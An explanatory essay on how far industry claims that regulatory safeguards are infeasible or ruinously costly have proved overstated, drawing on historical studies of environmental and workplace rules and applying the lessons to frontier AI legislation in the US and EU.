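# Industry overstatement of compliance costs and infeasibility, and what it tells AI rule-setters

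## What is being claimed when a developer calls a safeguard infeasible or ruinous?

Before governments adopt safety, health or environmental rules, the companies affected often warn that compliance will be very expensive, and sometimes that it is impossible. Economists have compared the cost forecasts for some of these rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace hazards, with what firms later spent, and many of the forecasts were too high. The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence, as legislators in the United States and Europe have begun to require safeguards from the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, protection against theft of the model, or testing before release. How much weight a developer's objection deserves depends partly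 on the historical record and partly on exactly what the developer is claiming.

Regulators have difficulty judging these claims because the party with the best information has a stake in the answer. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) observed that before an agency adopts a rule, the firms it would bind generally know more than the agency does about ways to comply. The gap is probably wider in AI. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examined systems that companies use only in-house and concluded that regulators cannot reliably determine independently which such systems exist or what they can do. The California and New York laws require developers to submit summaries of risk, but not the underlying evaluation data. A drug company, by contrast, must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols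 and results before and during testing.

The firm also gains from a weaker rule. If it faces no penalty for saying "impossible", and the agency cannot check, the statement is what economists call cheap talk: a firm that cannot comply and a firm that would rather not will both say it. This need not involve bad faith. Harrington and colleagues note that firms may overestimate costs honestly, because they have not yet invested in looking for cheaper methods. The regulator still cannot ignore these claims, since some are true and the firm is the one that would know.

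### Four different claims

"Infeasible" and "ruinous" cover at least four claims. They call for different evidence and, where they are true, for different responses.

The strictest claim is that the safeguard cannot be achieved at all, which is infeasibility in the proper sense. For example, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy that ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of that policy in February, it said that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements on its own. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that robust protection of model weights against state-level attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model.)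 One working example anywhere would disprove such a claim. Without one, a regulator would want the results of serious attempts, including attacks by outside testers on the best existing defences, and an explanation of the obstacle. The claim here covers only what is possible now, against the most capable attackers and without government help. It leaves open what a company could do against criminals, or with that help. Even if nobody can meet a requirement today, a regulator might still impose it, because regulators sometimes set "technology-forcing" rules, which go beyond existing technology so that firms will develop something new.

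A developer may instead accept that a safeguard works but object to the burden it imposes. A filter that reads every request to a model uses extra computing power, slows the answer and turns away some legitimate users. These burdens make up the safeguard overhead, and most of them can be measured by comparing the computing bill with and without the filter, timing the added delay and counting the share of harmless requests refused. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) object to a different measure, a law that applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They argue that such a law gives companies a reason to stay just under the threshold and regulators a reason to audit how they train, and that the audits become a substantial burden with no matching gain in safety. Assessing that claim would require knowing how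 many staff hours and how much money an audit takes. Whether a cost is ruinous also depends on the developer's resources. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the cost of producing a frontier system, meaning one of the most advanced, at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A five-million-dollar audit would equal half of one per cent of a billion-dollar development cost, but it could put a small start-up out of business.

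A developer may also object only to the deadline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December 2026 a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A developer could reasonably accept that duty and still say that four weeks is too short to find, vet and contract a competent auditor. Rule-setters could test this claim by asking which step takes longest, how many qualified auditors exist, what the company has done so far and whether its competitors are on track. If the claim holds up, the natural remedy is an extension, possibly with interim measures, because a tight deadline is not a reason to drop the requirement.

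The last claim is that a developer could adopt the safeguard but would lose to rivals who skip it. Anthropic has made this argument too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that under the old policy the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since otherwise it might fall behind, which it considers bad for safety. The strength of this kind of claim depends on who else the rule covers, whether rivals already have the safeguard, and how long the delay is compared with the developer's lead. A law that binds every domestic competitor removes much of the argument, which was about a promise one company had made alone.

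Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that countries which accept binding limits while adversaries proceed put themselves at a strategic disadvantage, and that nobody can verify a rival's compliance, because a training run on rented computers looks like weather forecasting from the outside. But he is arguing against limits on developing more capable systems, and he grants that domestic oversight can create transparency and accountability. His argument therefore has much less force against a duty to report incidents than against a cap on capabilities.

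When Anthropic changed its policy, it said both that it might be unable to reach the highest security on its own and that restraint by one company may achieve little. A listener could easily combine these claims into a general impression that the safeguards were unworkable. But better security engineering would address only the problem of protecting weights, and an agreement among developers would address only the concern about falling behind.

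### What counts as the cost

A claim about cost needs a number, and that number depends on what the estimator measures. An *ex ante estimate* forecasts a rule's cost before the rule takes effect. An *ex post estimate* is made after firms have complied. The *overstatement ratio* is the ex ante figure divided by the ex post figure, so a ratio above 1 means the forecast was too high.

The ex post figure is still an estimate, because it depends on a comparison with a world without the rule, which nobody observes. Analysts have to construct that baseline from their beliefs about what would have happened anyway, which is why Harrington and colleagues call its definition arbitrary to some degree. In AI, the choice of baseline can determine whether a rule looks expensive. If a developer already ran a misuse filter before a law passed and would have kept running it, the filter is not a cost of the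 law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. Their added cost may therefore be small even where a company's total spending on safety is large.

Unit cost, which is the cost per plant, product or ton, also differs from total cost, which is the unit cost multiplied by the number of units affected. Harrington and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented rule for an industry of 100 plants, each emitting 100 units of pollution a day. The rule requires each plant to cut its emissions to 25 units a day, and the agency expects this to cost $200,000 a plant. The table compares that forecast with five possible outcomes.

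| | Forecast | Cheaper controls | More plants | Cleaner plants | Weak compliance | Several errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of plants | 100 | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Daily emissions per plant, before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Daily emissions per plant, after | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Cost per plant | $200,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
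| Total cost | $20m | $10m | $30m | $20m | $20m | $20m |
| Total daily reduction, in units | 7,500 | 7,500 | 11,250 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Cost per unit of daily reduction | $2,667 | $1,333 | $2,667 | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |

"Cheaper controls" is what most people mean by an exaggerated forecast, and its overstatement ratio is 2 whichever cost one looks at. "Cleaner plants" is a baseline error. The equipment costs exactly what the agency said it would, but the plants were emitting only half as much as it had assumed, so the same $20 million buys a third of the reduction. The forecast was exactly right per plant but too low by a factor of three per unit of pollution removed.

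In the "several errors" column, the forecast was too high, correct or too low depending on the measure, so a critic of the industry and a critic of the rule could both quote a correct figure. Each plant spent half of what the agency predicted, so the forecast of cost per plant was too high, with a ratio of 2. There were twice as many plants as predicted, so the forecast of total cost was exactly right. Each unit of reduction cost $4,000 instead of the predicted $2,667, so the forecast of cost per unit was too low, with a ratio of about 0.67.

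Cost estimates can also differ in what they count. Harrington and colleagues found that agencies' estimates routinely included equipment and running costs but left out disrupted production, diverted management attention and discouraged investment. A developer's figure for an AI safeguard may well include product delays or research its staff did not do. Those can be real costs, but anyone comparing such a figure with the record of older rules has to check that both include the same items.

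### Capability thresholds

For AI, the number of units affected depends on the threshold the law sets. A capability threshold is a level of AI capability, or a proxy for it, at which extra duties begin. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* matches such thresholds with the safeguards they require. Legislators have mostly preferred training compute, a proxy that is easier to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and American bills often combine it with a test of computing cost or revenue.

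California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research finding ties that figure to catastrophic risk; it was a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Such a threshold can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gained much of its ability from computing for longer while it answers, which a count of training compute leaves out. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. A developer's forecast of its own cost per model can then be right while the total cost of the law comes out far higher than anyone expected, as in the "more plants" column. A complaint about cost may also be right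 about the threshold but wrong about the safeguard, if the safeguard is affordable for the companies the law was meant for and ruinous only for those it covered by accident.

Capability thresholds also change the claim that a developer can't comply in time. If a duty begins when a model reaches a given capability, the developer's own progress determines the deadline, and a developer that needs more time can get it by slowing down. "Not by the deadline" then becomes "not without letting rivals pass us", and the regulator has to examine it as a claim about competition.

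### Where the claims enter AI law

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's S.B. 53 in September 2025, and it has since taken effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December. Both laws require developers to publish a safety framework, assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Because developers write their own frameworks, their main opportunity to object that a rule was infeasible or too costly came earlier, while legislators were deciding what to leave out. New York's bill at first required evaluation by outside experts, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and was removed before the bill was signed. California's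 legislators added a similar requirement in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois kept one in S.B. 315, which should eventually provide direct evidence of whether developers can comply.

In the European Union, duties for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025, and a Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. The duties cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the state laws. Kwon and Casper explain that the provider of a model with systemic risk must reassess it when its capabilities change materially, but the provider decides what counts as material. A company that finds reassessment burdensome therefore has some room to conclude that nothing material has changed, without having to say that reassessment is too costly.

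Congress has passed nothing comparable, but three proposals were under consideration as of 4 December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the revised version. An earlier summary, issued in July by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), defined acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits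 outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a developer that forecast greater benefits would need less mitigation.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the release in Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system that requires approval before each release of an advanced model. Disputes over cost and delay would therefore arise separately for each model, typically when the model is finished but not yet released.

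The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors are asking for comments. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold models to government safety standards, and include civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow. The argument about foreign rivals would apply most strongly to that provision. Most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim calls the draft's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

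## How far did industry forecasts exceed what past rules cost?

Most research on the accuracy of cost forecasts examines regulators' forecasts. The usual evidence on industry's forecasts is four studies published between 1980 and 2002, all of which found that forecasts tended to be too high. But their samples are small, and the study with the most striking result includes few industry forecasts.

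### Capital spending in the 1970s

The consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett did the earliest of these studies in 1980, for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to Simpson's *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), the firm took five rules from the 1970s and compared the capital spending that industry and the EPA had each predicted with what companies spent between 1974 and 1977. Industry's forecast was too high in four of the five cases and the EPA's in three. A sixth comparison, on the price of new cars, was less clear.

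So industry did worse than the agency by one case. Harrington and colleagues report that the EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 per cent below actual spending to 156 per cent above it (forecast-to-actual ratios of 0.74 to 2.56). Industry's overestimates were somewhat larger.

The spending figures are weak. They came partly from a Census Bureau survey that asked companies for their total spending on pollution control, without separating one rule from another, so the totals could include equipment that companies would have installed anyway. Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett thought the survey was good enough for a rough comparison, but Harrington and colleagues call that highly debatable. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) points out that the study also covered only capital spending. A company that met a rule by buying cleaner fuel every year instead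 of installing equipment would have capital spending far below the forecast, even if the fuel was expensive.

### Twelve rules, and who made the forecasts

*Falling Prices* (Hodges 1997), a briefing paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, reported a much starker result. It covered twelve environmental and workplace rules begun between the 1970s and the 1990s. Simpson says that Hodges focused on industry's forecasts, and that the forecast exceeded the later cost figure in all twelve cases and was more than double it in eleven.

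But industry does not seem to have made most of the forecasts. Hodges and the economist Eban Goodstein summarised the research that same year in The American Prospect, a political magazine, and they usually say who made each forecast. The table lists the cases where they compare costs. OSHA is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, and CFCs are chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

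| Rule | Forecaster | Forecast | Later figure | Type of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene emissions | Chemical industry | $350,000 a plant | Almost nothing | Outcome |
| CFCs in car air conditioners | Carmakers | $650–$1,200 a car | $40–$400 a car | Outcome |
| Sulphur dioxide permits | Industry | $1,500 a ton | About $100 a ton | Market price |
| Asbestos at work | OSHA's consultants | Not given | Less than half the forecast | Outcome |
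| Coke ovens, worker exposure | OSHA's contractor | $200m to over $1bn | $160m | Outcome |
| Cotton dust | OSHA's consultants | $700m a year | $83m a year | Outcome, after OSHA changed the rule |
| Vinyl chloride | OSHA's consultants | $109m a year, for looser limits | About $20m a year | Outcome |
| CFC production | EPA | $3.55 a kilogram | $2.45 a kilogram | Later forecast |
| Coke ovens, air pollution | EPA | About $4bn | $250m–$400m | Later forecast |
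| Strip mining | Not stated | $6–$12 a ton of coal | $0.50–$1 a ton | Outcome |

Industry made only three of these ten forecasts. Agencies or their consultants made six, and the article does not say who made the one on strip mining. The finding that eleven of twelve forecasts were more than double the later figure is therefore poor evidence about what companies say when they oppose a rule. However, EPA (2014) acknowledged in a review of its own rules that it often has to get data on expected costs from the companies concerned, and that those companies may overstate the costs. A consultant's estimate that draws on company data is still different from a company's lobbying claim.

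Harrington and colleagues left industry's forecasts out of their study for this reason. They also had two objections to Goodstein and Hodges's comparisons. One was that some of the "later figures" are themselves forecasts. For example, the EPA's estimate of the cost of controlling air pollution from coke ovens fell by a factor of at least ten between 1987 and 1991, but the lower figure was still a forecast and doesn't show what steel companies ended up paying.

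The other objection, which Harrington and colleagues credit to a 1997 critique by Squitieri, concerns the baseline. Goodstein and Hodges do not examine how much pollution each rule removed, so they cannot tell whether a rule cost less than forecast because controls were cheaper, because plants were cleaner to begin with, or because compliance was weak.

Two cases in the table show why this matters. Harrington and colleagues trace the excessive asbestos forecast to wrong assumptions about how much of the material workers were breathing in. For the coke-oven rule on worker exposure, OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel firms would spend $93 million on equipment, but a later study by the accounting firm Arthur Andersen found that they had spent $1 million to $2 million. The forecast looks about fifty times too high, or more. Goodstein and Hodges say the firms met the standard without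 all of the equipment in the first year. However, Harrington and colleagues cite a retrospective study which found that the industry had spent so little mainly because it had not fully complied.

Another flaw in the cotton-dust comparison is that the $700 million forecast was for a draft of the rule, and OSHA relaxed the limit for parts of the textile industry before adopting it. Goodstein and Hodges call the changes small, but *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says the earlier versions were substantially stricter. The report instead compares the actual cost, $83 million a year, with the $280 million a year that OSHA forecast for the final rule, both in 1982 dollars. This fairer comparison lowers the overstatement ratio from more than 8 to about 3.4, which is still large.

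Goodstein and Hodges also examined a 1990 report on proposed amendments to the Clean Air Act, which the economist Robert Hahn and a co-author wrote for the Business Roundtable, an association of large companies. Hahn and his co-author predicted that controls on toxic air pollutants would directly eliminate at least 20,000 jobs, mostly because coke ovens would close, and called this a "rock-bottom estimate". Congress then passed a law that was in most respects stricter on these pollutants. Over almost seven years, fewer than 7,000 workers received the law's aid for people who lost their jobs because of it. Most were coal miners affected by a different part of the law, and none came from a closed coke plant. Aid claims are an imperfect count of lost jobs, but output from coke ovens and blast furnaces also rose between 1992 and 1995. Hahn's report had explicitly left out improvements in technology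 because they were hard to predict.

Outside the United States, Peter Bailey, Gary Haq and Andy Gouldson tested industry's claims more directly. Their 2002 work from the Stockholm Environment Institute examined the cost estimates industry presented while negotiating with regulators, which are the figures a rule-setter would most like to know about. Simpson reports that these estimates were consistently higher than the actual costs, but his summary doesn't give the number of rules or the size of the gap, so it supports only the claim that industry overestimated, not any claim about how much.

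### The vinyl chloride standard

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas that can cause liver cancer. In October 1974 OSHA cut the permitted exposure, averaged over an eight-hour shift, from 500 parts per million to 1. People who argue that industry exaggerates often cite this case. It involves two of the claims that developers now make about AI safeguards, that a requirement is impossible to meet and that it would be ruinous.

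The plastics industry made both claims. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, companies argued that the limit was infeasible, and opponents of the rule said it would threaten the survival of the vast majority of plants. Goodstein and Hodges quote the president of Firestone's plastics division as saying that a limit of 1 part per million "puts the vinyl plastics industry on a collision course with economic disaster".

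The dollar figures came from OSHA's technical consultant, who agreed with the industry that nobody could reach 1 part per million and therefore priced looser limits. The consultant expected a limit of 2 to 5 parts per million to cost $22 million a year in the plants that make the gas, and a limit of 10 to 15 to cost $87 million a year in the plants that turn it into PVC, for a total of $109 million a year. The Office of Technology Assessment also reports the consultant's estimate of about $1 billion in 1974 dollars for new equipment, extra running costs and the replacement of lost capacity. OSHA published no estimate of its own. Neither account contains a cost figure from the industry, so it would be wrong to quote the $109 million or the $1 billion as the industry's claim.

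OSHA adopted the limit anyway, and the industry sued. It argued that the health evidence did not justify so low a limit, and that OSHA had no authority to require controls that were not yet in commercial use. The Second Circuit Court of Appeals held that OSHA could issue rules that force companies to develop new technology if it had enough evidence that they could comply, and found that it had such evidence.

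The companies reached full compliance within 18 months, mostly through familiar measures: sealing leaks, improving ventilation, modifying reactors and automating parts of the process. Nobody in the rulemaking had foreseen a proprietary "stripping" process that removes leftover vinyl chloride from the plastic. It came onto the market within a year of the rule and improved PVC production as well as reducing exposure.

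The Office of Technology Assessment puts actual spending at $228 million to $278 million, so the consultant's total was between 3.6 and 4.4 times too high. Goodstein and Hodges use a Wharton School study, which estimated the cost for both kinds of plant at about $20 million a year. The consultant's $109 million is about 5.5 times that, but this ratio understates the overestimate because the $109 million was for a much easier rule. PVC prices rose by about 6 per cent. The industry lost a modest amount of capacity, and the Office of Technology Assessment found little sign of financial strain.

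The claim that the limit was impossible to meet was wrong, and so was the prediction of disaster. But a consultant working for the regulator reached the same technical conclusion, so the companies were not necessarily lying. The case is also weak evidence of how often such claims are wrong, because people remember it for the size of the error. The Office of Technology Assessment cautions that it is a poor guide to later practice. By the end of the 1970s, OSHA was doing fuller analyses and giving outsiders an earlier chance to criticise them.

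### Cars and fuels: cost or price?

Cars provide the most direct comparison between industry and regulator, because both often made forecasts for the same standard. *Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) compared forecasts from several sources with what happened to prices. By Simpson's count, it covered six fuel rules and eleven vehicle standards. Forecasts from all the sources tended to exceed the actual price changes, and the EPA's came closest.

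Chen, Abeles and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change*, seem to contradict this. Their report, which the University of California, Davis prepared for the state's air regulator, agrees that carmakers' forecasts tended to be too high, but its summary says that regulators' forecasts were typically too low. If that is right, actual costs tended to fall between the two sides' forecasts, and a rule-setter who relied on the agency's would have underestimated them.

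One possible explanation is that Anderson and Sherwood used the change in the price buyers pay, while Chen and colleagues were writing about the cost to the manufacturer. Price and cost can differ for years. Chen and colleagues cite a model by Crandall and others in which carmakers absorbed the whole cost of a new rule in the first year and passed on about two-thirds of it in the next.

Suppose a standard adds $300 to the cost of making a car and the EPA had predicted $270, which is 10 per cent too low. If the carmaker raises the price by only $200, a researcher who compares the forecast with the price increase will find it 35 per cent too high. When carmakers pass on two-thirds of the cost, measuring price increases instead of costs makes every overstatement ratio one and a half times as large.

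Chen and colleagues cite an EPA comparison of the forecast and actual costs of emission controls. The agency's own forecasts were mostly within 20 per cent of the actual cost, while manufacturers' forecasts ranged from 50 per cent below it to 140 per cent above. The table shows how those ranges would look to a researcher who measured prices instead of costs.

| Forecaster | Ratio of forecast to actual cost | Ratio of forecast to price change, if carmakers pass on two-thirds |
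|---|---|---|
| EPA | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Carmakers | 0.5 to 2.4 | 0.75 to 3.6 |

In the right-hand column, even the EPA's lowest forecasts look too high, but they are still more accurate than most of industry's. Anderson and Sherwood found a similar pattern. But this shows only that the explanation is possible. The two-thirds figure comes from one model of carmakers' behaviour, and Crandall and his co-authors note that the full cost may eventually reach the buyer. The studies also cover different rules. Chen and colleagues concentrated on the standards of 1975 and 1979–81, whereas Anderson and Sherwood studied rules that followed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. Regulators could have underestimated costs in one period and overestimated them in the other.

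Measuring by price can also make a regulator's forecast look far too low. A study for American truck dealers used manufacturers' invoices to check the EPA's forecasts for the 2004, 2007 and 2010 emission rules for trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking's *EPA Cost Estimates Way Off the Mark* reports that the EPA had predicted an increase of about $5,000, while prices rose by more than $21,000. The dealers had an interest in the result, and NADA, the car dealers' association, used it to attack proposed fuel-economy rules. A surcharge on an invoice may also include profit.

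Prices also change for reasons unrelated to a rule. An article in Access Magazine estimated that regulation accounted for one-fifth to one-third of the increase in American vehicle prices from 1967 to 2001. A study that uses prices to judge a forecast must first remove the other two-thirds or more, and any error in doing so may be as large as the rule's effect.

There may be no contradiction. The comparison that Chen and colleagues cite gives a range of 20 per cent either side of the actual cost, which does not support their summary that regulators typically guessed low. The EPA was also assessing its own work in that comparison. Even so, carmakers' forecasts were much less reliable than the agency's and erred further on the high side, although some were only half the actual cost.

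### The size of the overstatement

Few figures remain once forecasts by agencies and consultants are excluded. Carmakers forecast emission-control costs at up to 2.4 times the actual figure. Chen and colleagues report that industry's predicted price increases for cleaner-burning gasoline were in some cases two to four times higher than the real ones. Carmakers' forecast for air conditioners without CFCs was about four times the later cost, comparing the middle of each range, but only 1.6 times when their lowest forecast is compared with the highest later cost. Goodstein and Hodges put the real cost of complying with sulphur dioxide rules at between a quarter and an eighth of industry's forecast, though low permit prices partly reflected a generous supply of permits. The benzene forecast has no meaningful ratio, because the plants switched to other chemicals and the cost almost disappeared.

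Industry forecasts in this small group commonly overstated costs by a factor of two to four, and some were further off. Averaging the figures would be a mistake because they mix the cost of a car part with the price of a gallon of fuel, and researchers did not choose the cases at random. Goodstein and Hodges collected rules that already had a later cost estimate, and they limited their claim to rules that cut pollution at its source. They report in the same article that forecasts for programmes that clean up existing pollution were too low.

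The studies are also not independent. Fraas and colleagues found that the early reviews cover a small and often overlapping set of rules, and they regard the conclusion that forecasts ran high as "largely suggestive". The EPA concluded in its 2014 review that there were too few after-the-fact studies to establish any general tendency in its own forecasts. Even fewer such studies exist for industry's forecasts.

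Companies may also prefer not to give a number. GAO's *Motor Vehicle Regulations*, a report by Congress's auditors, found that carmakers did not want to seem to oppose safety or clean air because of the cost, so they were more likely to comment on a rule's technical aspects. In the debate over fuel economy, they argued mainly about whether the technology could meet the standard. We can't calculate an overstatement ratio for such a claim, only check whether companies later complied, as they did with vinyl chloride. These studies compared costs or prices, so they do not show how often claims of infeasibility proved false.

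## Were regulators' own estimates biased, or only inaccurate?

Researchers have checked many government agencies' cost forecasts against later results, but few of industry's. The agency forecasts are also evidence about industry's claims, because agencies get most of their cost data from the companies they regulate. Harrington and colleagues describe several ways industry can influence an agency's estimate. An agency may seek help from a trade association, which can collect figures from its members, as the EPA did with the American Forest and Paper Association when it wrote rules for pulp and paper mills. It may hire a contractor, who then hires industry experts, often former employees of the companies concerned. And when an industry publishes its own cost study, the agency has to explain why its figure differs, which may lead it to raise its estimate. If companies exaggerate and agencies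 fail to correct for it, the agencies' forecasts should be too high as well.

An agency that regularly overestimates costs will tend to choose weaker rules than it should, but people disagree about which way agencies err. In 1998 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal regulations, observed that industry representatives and think tanks thought agencies' cost estimates were too low, while public interest groups and the agencies themselves thought they were too high.

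A forecaster is biased if its errors lean one way on average. An unbiased forecaster can still be very inaccurate, making large errors that cancel out over many forecasts. The difference matters when correcting a forecast. Halving an agency's cost estimates helps if they are typically twice the real cost, but it introduces a bias if they are right on average and often far off.

### What Harrington and colleagues found

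Harrington and colleagues published their study twice, as a working paper on 25 rules in 1999 and as a journal article on 28 rules in 2000. For the working paper, they searched the literature and asked more than 50 experts for examples. They included a rule if an agency with expertise in cost analysis had forecast its cost and someone, usually an academic or independent analyst, had later produced a fairly detailed estimate of the real cost. Several experts were sure that such evidence existed for particular rules, but the researchers could not find it. The final sample had ten rules from the EPA, eight from OSHA, four from California and three from abroad, including road charges in Singapore and in Bergen, Norway.

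They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the forecast's own margin of error, or within 25 per cent of it where the agency had given a single number. So a forecast of $100 million was accurate if the rule cost between $75 million and $125 million. They scored three things separately: how much pollution or exposure the rule removed, the unit cost, and the total cost. These are the results in the working paper:

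| | Forecast too high | About right | Too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Unit cost | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

According to the working paper's abstract, agencies underestimated the total cost of six rules. The correct number is two, and six is the number of rules whose unit costs they underestimated. In the 2000 article, Harrington and colleagues found that agencies had overestimated total costs for 14 of the 28 rules and underestimated them for three.

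Total costs therefore look clearly overestimated. One reason is that many rules removed less pollution than the agency expected, either because there was less to remove or because firms did not fully comply. "Society pays less, and it gets less," Harrington and colleagues write. In four of the twelve overestimates of total cost, they mark compliance as substantially different from what the agency had planned. One of the four is OSHA's 1978 rule on workplace lead. OSHA expected smelters and other plants to install engineering controls, but employers relied mainly on protective gear for workers, and airborne lead levels remained extremely high for years. Meeting the rule as OSHA intended would have cost more per unit than OSHA forecast, even though firms spent less in total than it forecast.

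The unit-cost forecasts are a better guide to whether the agencies knew what controls cost, and here the type of rule makes a large difference. Eight of the 25 rules relied on economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits or road charges. The rest were conventional rules, which set a limit or a requirement for each firm or product. Sorting the rule-by-rule results in the working paper's appendix by type gives this picture:

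| Type of rule | Unit cost too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive-based, all agencies | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Conventional, EPA | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Conventional, OSHA | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conventional, California and Ontario | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All rules | 12 | 7 | 6 |

Agencies overestimated the unit cost of seven of the eight incentive-based rules, and may also have overestimated that of the eighth, which cut the lead in petrol. For the 17 conventional rules, their estimates were too high for five, too low for six and about right for six. The EPA never overestimated the unit cost of a conventional rule in this sample, although three of its four underestimates were for small rules.

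So most of the apparent bias in unit costs comes from rules that create a market in which one firm can pay another to take on its duties. Neither California's nor New York's frontier AI law creates such a market.

The results also depend on which forecast the researchers chose. The EPA made two forecasts of the cost of phasing out CFCs, one in 1986 and one in 1988. The first was too high, while the second contained one scenario that was about right and another that was too low. Harrington and colleagues used the first because it had more influence on the American decision to sign the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals. That is a sensible reason, but using the final forecast for every rule would have reduced their count of overestimates by one.

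Forecasts of total cost seem to have improved. They were too high for all five federal rules from before 1981, when the White House began to review agencies' analyses more closely. For the later federal rules with a clear result, five forecasts were too high, two were too low and four were about right. The improvement came from better forecasts of how much pollution each rule would remove. Unit-cost forecasts were no more accurate than before.

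Harrington and colleagues concluded firmly that the evidence from the EPA and OSHA does not support some critics' claim that agencies understate costs because they want to regulate more. The evidence does not show that industry's data were sound either. An even split between overestimates and underestimates of unit costs could mean that companies supplied honest figures, or that they inflated the figures and the agencies either corrected them or made offsetting mistakes.

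### Other reviews of agency forecasts

In 1995, the Office of Technology Assessment compared OSHA's forecasts with the outcomes of eight rules. For a good number of them, including the cotton-dust rule, industry spent considerably less than OSHA had predicted. Simpson goes further, saying that every numerical forecast in the office's report exceeded the actual cost. But Harrington and colleagues, who used the same report for most of their OSHA cases, record two exceptions. A rule on ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, cost slightly more than forecast, partly because firms did more than it required. Another rule, on powered work platforms, saved less money than OSHA had predicted.

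The Office of Technology Assessment also checked OSHA's predictions about feasibility, which the cost studies leave out. OSHA must make such a prediction in each rulemaking because it has to show that an industry can comply before it adopts a standard. The standards it judged feasible usually were, with a few failures. OSHA was therefore better at predicting whether firms could comply than how they would do it or what they would pay. This finding is more relevant than any cost ratio to a regulator facing a claim that a safeguard is impossible. However, eight rules is a small sample, and OSHA had already rejected anything it thought unachievable.

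OMB published the largest comparison in 2005, and its results were the least dramatic. According to Simpson, it covered 47 rules from 1976 to 1995: 18 from the EPA, 13 from OSHA, eight on road safety, and the other eight from the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Two smaller studies followed in 2006, one of British rules and one of European Union rules. Simpson also summarises these, and the table shows the results of all three.

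| Review | Rules compared | Forecast too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Britain, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| European Union, 2006 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

All four of the European Union's overestimates were by a factor of two or more. The British study used the same 25 per cent band as Harrington and colleagues, two of whom were among its authors. The study of the European Union's rules also reported an earlier comparison of forecasts from 1989 with estimates from 2001 for eight Dutch rules under a 1988 environmental plan. Five of the forecasts were too high, but only one was at least double the later estimate. Together, the Dutch forecasts came to slightly over €12 billion, which was 13 per cent too high. The researchers credited this accuracy to the Netherlands' relatively good statistics and studies.

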